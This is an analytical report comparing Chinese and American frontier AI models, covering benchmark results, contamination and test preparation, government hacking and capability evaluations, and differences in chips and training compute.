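*China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) says that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes him as putting the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks".

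In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz called the Axios claim wrong. He thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Axios had relied on Arena, where K3 ranked first in front-end coding, and he considered one leaderboard far too little evidence. He also noted that Moonshot had run all its tests at maximum effort, which uses many more tokens than rivals' models typically need for similar tasks. He suspected that K3 would do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had trained it on outputs from Claude.

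The two sides were partly measuring different things. On Artificial Analysis's main index, scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models with similar scores, but on the ECI the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score. Agentic work and short coding problems, which K3 was especially good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis rated K3 727 points above K2.6, which on the usual chess scale means winning more than 98% of direct comparisons. K3 was 31 points behind Fable 5 on that test, although it needed nearly an hour per task. It did much worse in the British and American governments' hacking tests, so it did not reproduce the most distinctive part of the Mythos jump.

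"Weeks" is therefore a fair description of K3's lag in some kinds of commercially useful work, but not in general capability. Mowshowitz's six months is near the upper end of the estimates for general capability. The newsletter Interconnects gave a middle estimate, that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

Mowshowitz also objected that K3's preliminary ECI score was "exactly on the Chinese trend line", and doubted that the model was much better than one would expect from 2.8 trillion parameters. The score later rose from 155.5 to 157.3, which weakens his first point. His second point supports general scaling, because if K3 improved about as much as expected for its size, then a much larger model brought the usual gain in Beijing too. Mowshowitz did expect it to be a while before Moonshot could make another such increase in size.

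Scaling01 also estimated how long China would take to catch up with Mythos Preview. Extending the trend for Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, while extending Moonshot's own trend gave late December 2026. Moonshot probably caught up sooner than either forecast. Its K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index that Raschka used, and Fable 5 is probably at least as capable overall as Mythos Preview. If so, the delay was between six and seven months, close to the average Chinese lag since 2023.

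### How long earlier jumps took to spread

OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Models of that size appeared in three other countries within 15 months. In China, Huawei announced PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, in April 2021. In South Korea, Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion, a month later. Israel's AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, that August. Their size doesn't prove that these models matched GPT-3's ability, and Epoch AI's current data don't go back far enough to check.

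The table shows how long each developer took to release a model that scored higher on the index than the original GPT-4 (March 2023), and one that scored higher than o1-preview (September 2024). It covers only models that Epoch AI has scored, so some of the true delays may be shorter.

| Developer | Country | Months to pass GPT-4 | Months to pass o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 12 | 5 |
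| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 14 | 4 |
| Meta | US | 16 | 19 |
| Mistral | France | 16 | 19 |
| Alibaba | China | 18 | 7 |
| xAI | US | 21 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | 21 | 4 |

GPT-4 was hard for everyone to match. Anthropic was the fastest and needed almost a year, and Meta passed GPT-4 one day before Mistral did. Being American gave Anthropic and Meta some advantage, but much less than one would expect if only American companies had known the method.

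Reasoning models spread much faster, and not along national lines. DeepSeek took about as long as Google DeepMind to pass o1-preview, and a month less than Anthropic. Meta, which had far more money and chips than DeepSeek, took over a year longer. Mistral took 19 months, but it was within half a point after eight. The full version of o1 was harder to match. The first Chinese model to score higher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1's release.

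Reasoning models are the best case for comparing jumps, because the American gain was large and the Chinese gain came before most American companies had made a similar one. R1 was 5.7 points above a line through the previous five Chinese records, and o1-mini was 4.0 points above Epoch AI's line for American models without reasoning. But the followers had a great advantage, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, even if it hadn't published the details.

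### Whether any jump began outside the United States

Judged by score alone, other countries' models have not made jumps as large as American models have. On the ECI, foreign developers' largest gains only brought them to levels an American model had already reached. K3's first place in front-end coding is a narrow exception.

Methods have a more mixed history. DeepSeek introduced the reinforcement-learning technique behind R1 in its *DeepSeekMath* paper of February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI was still the first to use reinforcement learning to greatly improve general capability, but DeepSeek was the first to publish a full account of how to do it, and developers such as Mistral then used the method. R1 also influenced American products. DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden, and Mowshowitz thinks this pushed other companies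 to show their models' reasoning and to release some models sooner.

DeepSeek became famous mainly for its low costs. Reports in early 2025 described a "six million dollar model", but Mowshowitz explains that this figure covered only the computing cost of training DeepSeek-V3, while people compared it with the whole budgets of American companies. A fair comparison still favoured DeepSeek, but by much less.

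Chinese models' lower prices also don't amount to a consistent jump in efficiency. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, far less than Fable 5's $2.75 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.06.

Training compute provides stronger evidence of a jump. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, general progress in methods would have cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. K2.5's lower score accounts for another factor of about 1.6, which leaves the model roughly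 three times as efficient as expected. This may be a real jump in efficiency that began in China. But Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot could have saved much of the compute by learning from the outputs of American models.

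## Results on tests that developers could not prepare for

Chinese models generally look further behind on private tests than on public ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind leading American models in April 2026, while CAISI, which used some private tests, put it about eight months behind. But a private test doesn't always show a wider gap. On a private test of office work, only one model beat Kimi K3 when K3 was released, and that model had come out five weeks earlier.

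### How a score can rise faster than ability

Developers collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions, so answers often leak into the training data by accident. Researchers call this contamination. If a model can solve a share p of the questions on its own, and has memorized the answers to a random share c of them, then

score = p + c × (1 − p)

A model that can solve half the questions on a benchmark and has memorized a fifth of the answers would score 60% instead of 50%. If the benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the higher score would make the model look two ECI points more capable, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier. The model would have to memorize more than 40% of the answers to look four months more advanced. Leaks on that scale are plausible for old and famous benchmarks, but less so for recent ones.

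Developers can also train for a benchmark without seeing its questions, by collecting or generating many similar tasks and using reinforcement learning on them. The model does get better at that kind of task, and some of the improvement carries over to real work, but its score rises by more than its general ability. scaling01 lists this as one possible reason for the fast Chinese progress on Artificial Analysis's main index, since the index covers well-known skills that are easy to practise with reinforcement learning.

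Longer reasoning also raises scores, because a model that writes more tokens can check its work or try several approaches before answering. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens on the same index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Its answers may be better, but some of the improvement comes from using more tokens on each question.

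Held-out tests work well against memorized answers, since developers never had the answers, but less well against training for a benchmark. ARC-AGI-2, for example, has public and private puzzles in the same format, so a developer can practise the format on the public ones. To find out whether the skill carries over to other tasks, testers need a new kind of task. Private questions also don't control for how many tokens a model uses, so testers have to set a fixed token budget.

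Private test questions can also leak. To test a closed model, researchers usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers, whereas they can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Leaks are therefore more likely to help closed models. For large open-weight models, many testers instead rent access from an outside provider that promises not to keep the questions. If the provider has set the model up badly, the model's score will be too low. Both problems make Chinese models look further behind than they are.

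### Public and private benchmarks compared

In a comparison using nine public and eight private benchmarks, made before Kimi K3 came out, the best open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone, except in the period before July 2024.

The researchers set thresholds along each benchmark's scale, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. If the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair only once.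 They left out a threshold if some model that hadn't taken the test would probably have crossed it first.

This produced only about 110 data points covering more than three years, or between six and seven per benchmark. Few of them concern the models of 2026. Many also depend on a guess about how an untested model would have done. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial guesses, and the researchers overruled some of them, each time to include a data point that Claude had rejected. The estimates could easily be off by a month or two.

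Contamination and training for benchmarks are plausible explanations for the difference of about four months between public and private tests, but so is the difference in what the tests measure. The public benchmarks are largely mathematics competitions, exam questions and coding exercises, while the private ones include research mathematics, abstract puzzles and long software tasks. Chinese models may be weaker at the kinds of tasks in the private tests, in which case publishing the questions wouldn't close the gap.

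Some of the private tests may also exaggerate the lag. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize has sent its semi-private puzzles to the developers of closed models to test those models. If this access helped an American model reach a threshold early, the measured lag is too long. Four months is therefore probably an upper estimate of how much preparation for public tests has shortened the apparent lag of open-weight models.

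In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The trend is more believable because it appears in two separate sets of benchmarks, though it is still based on few data points.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. It ran the model on cloud GPUs with the highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek's other recommended settings. It first checked this set-up for mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

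The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI describes two of them as held out. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
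| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
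| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | CAISI's combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but trailed it by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out tests.

Two comparisons in the table cast doubt on what looks like a clear case of preparation for public benchmarks. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from hacking puzzles on a public website and does not count as held out. And GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. Either OpenAI also trained its small model too narrowly, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The mathematics tests barely separate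 them, since every score is at least 90%.

A similar pattern appeared in late 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight well-known benchmarks. K2 Thinking came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and slightly beat it on one of the two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. All eight benchmarks were public, so the gap in hacking appeared even on questions that developers could have prepared for.

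CAISI combined the nine results with a simple form of item response theory. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro's chance is 20%, GPT-5.5's is about 78%. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time, and a small test might not reveal the difference. Allowing for CAISI's margins of error, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are probably between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's.

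CAISI found that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, while DeepSeek's technical report made it look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were at least six months newer than GPT-5. Part of this difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to a list of tests before it knew the results.

### Whether to trust an American agency's tests

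CAISI is hardly neutral, since it evaluates Chinese models to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan and describes itself as a key part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate because the model attempted only some of the tasks.

In judging CAISI's estimate of the lag, its choice of weights matters more than any suspicion of bad faith. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so among the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond counted for a fifth of the total each and PortBench for a tenth. These three tests, on which V4 Pro did worst, made up half of the total weight, while mathematics, where it nearly matched GPT-5.5, made up only a fifth. Equal weighting is reasonable, but someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for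 a much shorter lag.

Most evidence from other sources still points in the same direction. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the lower end of the eight to ten months in the 17-benchmark comparison, though both include ARC-AGI-2. A strict comparison of scores on the public ECI also puts V4 Pro more than eight months behind, although Epoch AI's more generous average for open-weight models is four months.

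UK AISI's results for V4 Pro are mixed. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was released. The institute thinks its methods slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

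ARC-AGI-2 alone also gives a lag shorter than eight months. American models first reached roughly V4 Pro's level on that test in November 2025, about five months before V4 Pro's release. A range of five to nine months therefore fits the evidence for V4 Pro better than any single figure. DeepSeek's results imply a lag of two months, which could be right only if nearly all the outside tests were wrong in the same direction.

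Sources disagree more about the trend. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, which matches the 17-benchmark comparison, but UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns general ability and the second only hacking.

### Kimi K3 and hacking

Kimi K3 fell short of its reputation most clearly in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in this field. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026).

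K3 never reached the highest level of severity, at which an attacker can take over the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3's overall score was almost half of theirs, which understates the gap in the most serious attacks.

In the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. K3's one success is still significant, because it means that the model can sometimes attack a small and poorly defended network without help. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route to the end.

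The testers called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, which would otherwise have refused many of the tasks. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these tasks.

K3 probably scored low on ExploitBench because Moonshot hadn't trained it much for this kind of work. The benchmark is public, so secrecy doesn't explain the score. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation, that K3 learned partly from the outputs of American models and picked up only some of their abilities.

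It is hard to tell from K3.1 Pro whether Moonshot has narrowed this gap. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A low score on a hacking test might therefore reflect Moonshot's caution more than the limits of what it can build.

### Reasoning, mathematics and long tasks

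ARC-AGI-2 asks a model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, so it is hard to prepare for by memorizing facts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in a public competition in 2025 solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than xAI's Grok 4, which was more than six months older. Three months after Kimi K2.5's release, V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's test, so Chinese developers made rapid progress on this kind of puzzle.

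The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds whose rules a model has to discover by acting in them. In May 2026, models still scored too low on it for the results to show anything about the gap between countries. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even a model with a tenth of GPT-5.5's score would have been less than half a percentage point behind it.

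K3 did much worse in mathematics than in coding. It scored 39% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder, while some American models scored close to 90%, which is again a difference of about 14 to 1 in odds. In scaling01's comparison, K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, although that model was seven months old. But V4 Pro had almost matched GPT-5.5 on contest mathematics in April, so Chinese models had caught up on problems for talented students but not on problems for researchers.

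Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's questions and corrected them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. A gap of 50 percentage points is too large for faulty questions to explain. OpenAI's access to the problems probably doesn't explain it either, since Anthropic's models also do well.

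METR compares models by time horizon, here the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and many are private. In a preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, so it lagged by around eight months. GPT-5, released three months before K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

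K2 Thinking is the newest Chinese model in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose latest listed update is from May 2026, so the list provides no evidence about V4 Pro or K3. METR evaluates only some releases, and for open-weight models it needs a provider that runs them correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. The best American models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably, since METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

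### Office work and everyday use

The best evidence that a Chinese model's improvement was real comes from AA-Briefcase, whose long office tasks are private. Moonshot's K3 scored more than 700 points higher on it than K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3's analysis was almost as good as Claude Fable 5's, though GPT-5.6 Sol was better at presenting results. Moonshot could have trained K3 on similar office work, but K3 couldn't have memorized the answers. A gain that large on unseen tasks would be useful to customers whatever its cause.

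K3's result was more modest in the tax section of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, where it scored 13.4%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol scored 17.1%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.9%, and Mistral Large 3 scored 0%. All these models failed most of the tasks, so their order matters less than it would on an easier test. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still need more of it.

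Another approach is to test models on users' own work, so that developers can't prepare for specific questions. Agent Arena, a ranking by the comparison site Arena, uses sessions in which a model carries out a long task for a real user. It collects signs of success and failure, such as praise, complaints, corrections and commands that produce errors. Because the model handling the work varies at random, Arena can estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average one.

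K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The ranking used more than 17,500 sessions. K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better than the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3. K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index, but the two rankings include different models, so the difference is only weak evidence that it does better on benchmarks than in use.

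K3.1 Pro's results on the separate signals are more informative than its rank. It made far fewer errors than K3 when running commands, and its performance on this measure rose from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above. Users also praised it more and complained less. But the rate at which users explicitly confirmed that it had completed their task hardly changed, at 3.9% above average compared with 3.8% for K3, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026).

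On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, the same two models scored 65.7% and 13%, as 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* reported. That gain is much larger than the one in real use, so K3.1 Pro's training probably fitted the benchmark unusually well. Moonshot's own table of results, which 问舟 reproduces, supports this. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by more than seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored 38.1% to GPT-6 Astra's 68.1% on the related Terminal-Bench-Science. A model with better general command-line skills should have done well on both, unless it lacked the scientific knowledge.

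Usage data has its own distortions. People may give a model easier work if they don't trust it yet, and many never confirm that a task is finished, even when it is. Agent Arena's results are therefore better for checking whether a benchmark gain is plausible than for measuring a lag in months.

### How much of the gain survives

We can roughly estimate how much of V4 Pro's reported improvement was real using CAISI's scale. Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model before it, had about 600 points. DeepSeek's results implied that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6, which had 999 points, so the reported gain was at most about 400 points. CAISI measured a gain of 200, so at least half of the reported improvement was real. The share is higher if Moonshot's own results also overstated K2.5's ability.

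The lag varies much more between fields than between public indices. The table gives the most recent result in each field that allows the lag to be estimated in months.

| Field | Test | Chinese model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | AA-Briefcase | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 month |
| Short hacking tasks | UK AISI's 70 tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 5 months |
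| Attacks on whole networks | UK AISI's simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Research mathematics | FrontierMath | Kimi K3, July 2026 | more than 7 months |
| Long software tasks | METR's time horizons | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 8 months |

The figure for long software tasks is a year old and may well be too high now. Web-page coding, in which K3 ranked first, isn't in the table because that ranking is based on users' preferences rather than a hidden set of answers.

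K3.1 Pro is newer than every model in the table. On an updated version of AA-Briefcase it scored 1,678, level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,672 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 1,569. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,803. On the Elo scale used in chess, that lead means it would win about two-thirds of direct comparisons with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has therefore kept its position in office work against a newer generation of American models. FrontierMath would be a harder test of whether the extra reinforcement learning has improved K3.1 Pro more generally.

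## Chips and training compute

A shortage of chips could explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. With twentyfold yearly growth, the lag formula converts a fivefold deficit into a lag of about six months. Most estimates of the actual lag are between four and seven months. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The compute used to train a particular model also doesn't predict its score well. Chips probably matter at least as much for finding better methods as for training the finished model.

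### Who has the chips

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76. The measure ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice. Epoch AI has described the software for these chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

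According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very little. These shares are based on where the chips are located, but American companies also own most of them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the main US-based cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022.

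Who uses the chips matters most for training, but this is the hardest thing to count because Chinese companies can rent American chips. The same post estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is nearly half of the world's supply and is surely far too high, but even the bottom is large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, its main AI chip, by the end of March 2026, which is about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies may therefore have rented at least as much computing power abroad as Huawei had sold in 910C chips.

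Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. By these estimates, xAI alone had about as much computing power as all of Huawei's 910C chips combined, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had more.

China is further behind the United States in chips than in data centres and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Their figures include data centres used for non-AI work, but China's deficit in chips is about twice its deficit in power, so chips are more likely to be the bottleneck.

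### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof. From this they estimated how much heat each building could remove, and so how much electricity its computers could use. They excluded the northern part of the campus, where the buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The remaining four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. They inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

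Three of the four buildings at Horinger seem to be running. In one image, the cooling tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which show that they were moving. The three buildings hold roughly 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

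In Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites, a Google data centre held the record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so by this measure Horinger is more than two years behind the American frontier. The gap is widening, because the record has been doubling every seven months, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

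Chinese models are much less than two years behind Western ones, partly because Chinese developers rent chips abroad and can use several sites, and partly because training one model takes much less compute than a site like Colossus 2 provides.

### Training, experiments and serving users

A developer has to divide its chips between training its next model, running experiments and answering users' requests. The final training run can be a small part of the total.

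A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take 2.9 million chip-days on H100s, assuming each chip achieves 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Anthropic had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could do that much work in three days, though in practice a developer would use a fraction of its chips for several weeks. Horinger's chips could do the same work in about five weeks if they ran as efficiently, which they probably wouldn't.

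The cost is also small compared with a leading company's budget. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November. At that price, the run would cost about $200 million. That is about 2% of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, which Epoch AI's Josh You puts at almost $10 billion in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

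The rest goes to serving customers and to research, which includes generating training data, trying out reinforcement learning, and testing ideas that mostly fail. Few developers publish the split. Research needs large experiments as well as many small ones, because some problems only show up at scale. For example, Moonshot's unstable attention scores appeared in a trial of a model with 9 billion active parameters. A company with few chips can test fewer ideas and has to test them on smaller models.

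Serving users takes compute that could go to research, so a follower can be further behind in research compute than in total compute. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and needs 50 to serve its customers, while a follower has 20 and needs 14. The follower has a fifth of the leader's total compute but less than an eighth of its research compute. Publishing a model's weights eases this somewhat, since other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

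### Similar scores from very different amounts of compute

If compute were all that mattered, models trained with more of it would score higher. Epoch AI's table of 2025 models allows a rough comparison. It lists estimates of training compute and how sure Epoch AI is of each one.

| Model | Country | Release in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
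| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | US | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
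| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.1 |

xAI used nearly ninety times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, and the two models scored about the same. That is a huge difference. In the Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times the compute was worth about 9 ECI points, so with equally good methods Grok 3 should have been almost 18 points ahead.

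The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because R1 is a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 does not use extended reasoning. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 is a closer match. Grok 3 beat it by 2 points with a hundred times the compute, so post-training explains only a small part of the difference. Errors in the compute estimate can't explain all of it either, because even if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 were ten times too high, xAI would still have used about nine times as much compute as DeepSeek for an equal score.

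DeepSeek was far more efficient than xAI, but this doesn't show that Chinese developers are generally more efficient than American ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and scored the same, though it was released seven months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat xAI's Grok 4 with less than a seventh of Grok 4's estimated compute. Efficiency differs at least as much between American companies as between the two countries, and xAI is the outlier in the comparisons with both DeepSeek and OpenAI.

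Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 is a better test of the two countries' leading developers. K2 Thinking scored 5 points lower with about a sixteenth of the compute. Based on the Llama figures, a sixteenfold difference in compute should produce an 11-point gap. After adjusting for general progress in the three months between the releases, the comparison puts Moonshot at almost three times OpenAI's efficiency, similar to the result for the later Kimi K2.5.

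That factor of three is uncertain because Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. If GPT-5's true training compute were a third of the estimate, Moonshot's advantage would disappear. Distillation could also explain the advantage, since a student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. The same applies to gpt-oss-120b if OpenAI trained it on the outputs of its own larger models.

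### Kaplan's account

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The disclosure gave outsiders a reason to doubt their estimates of training compute.

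Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. "Algorithmic progress" is a loose term, since people usually count better data as part of it, as Epoch AI points out.

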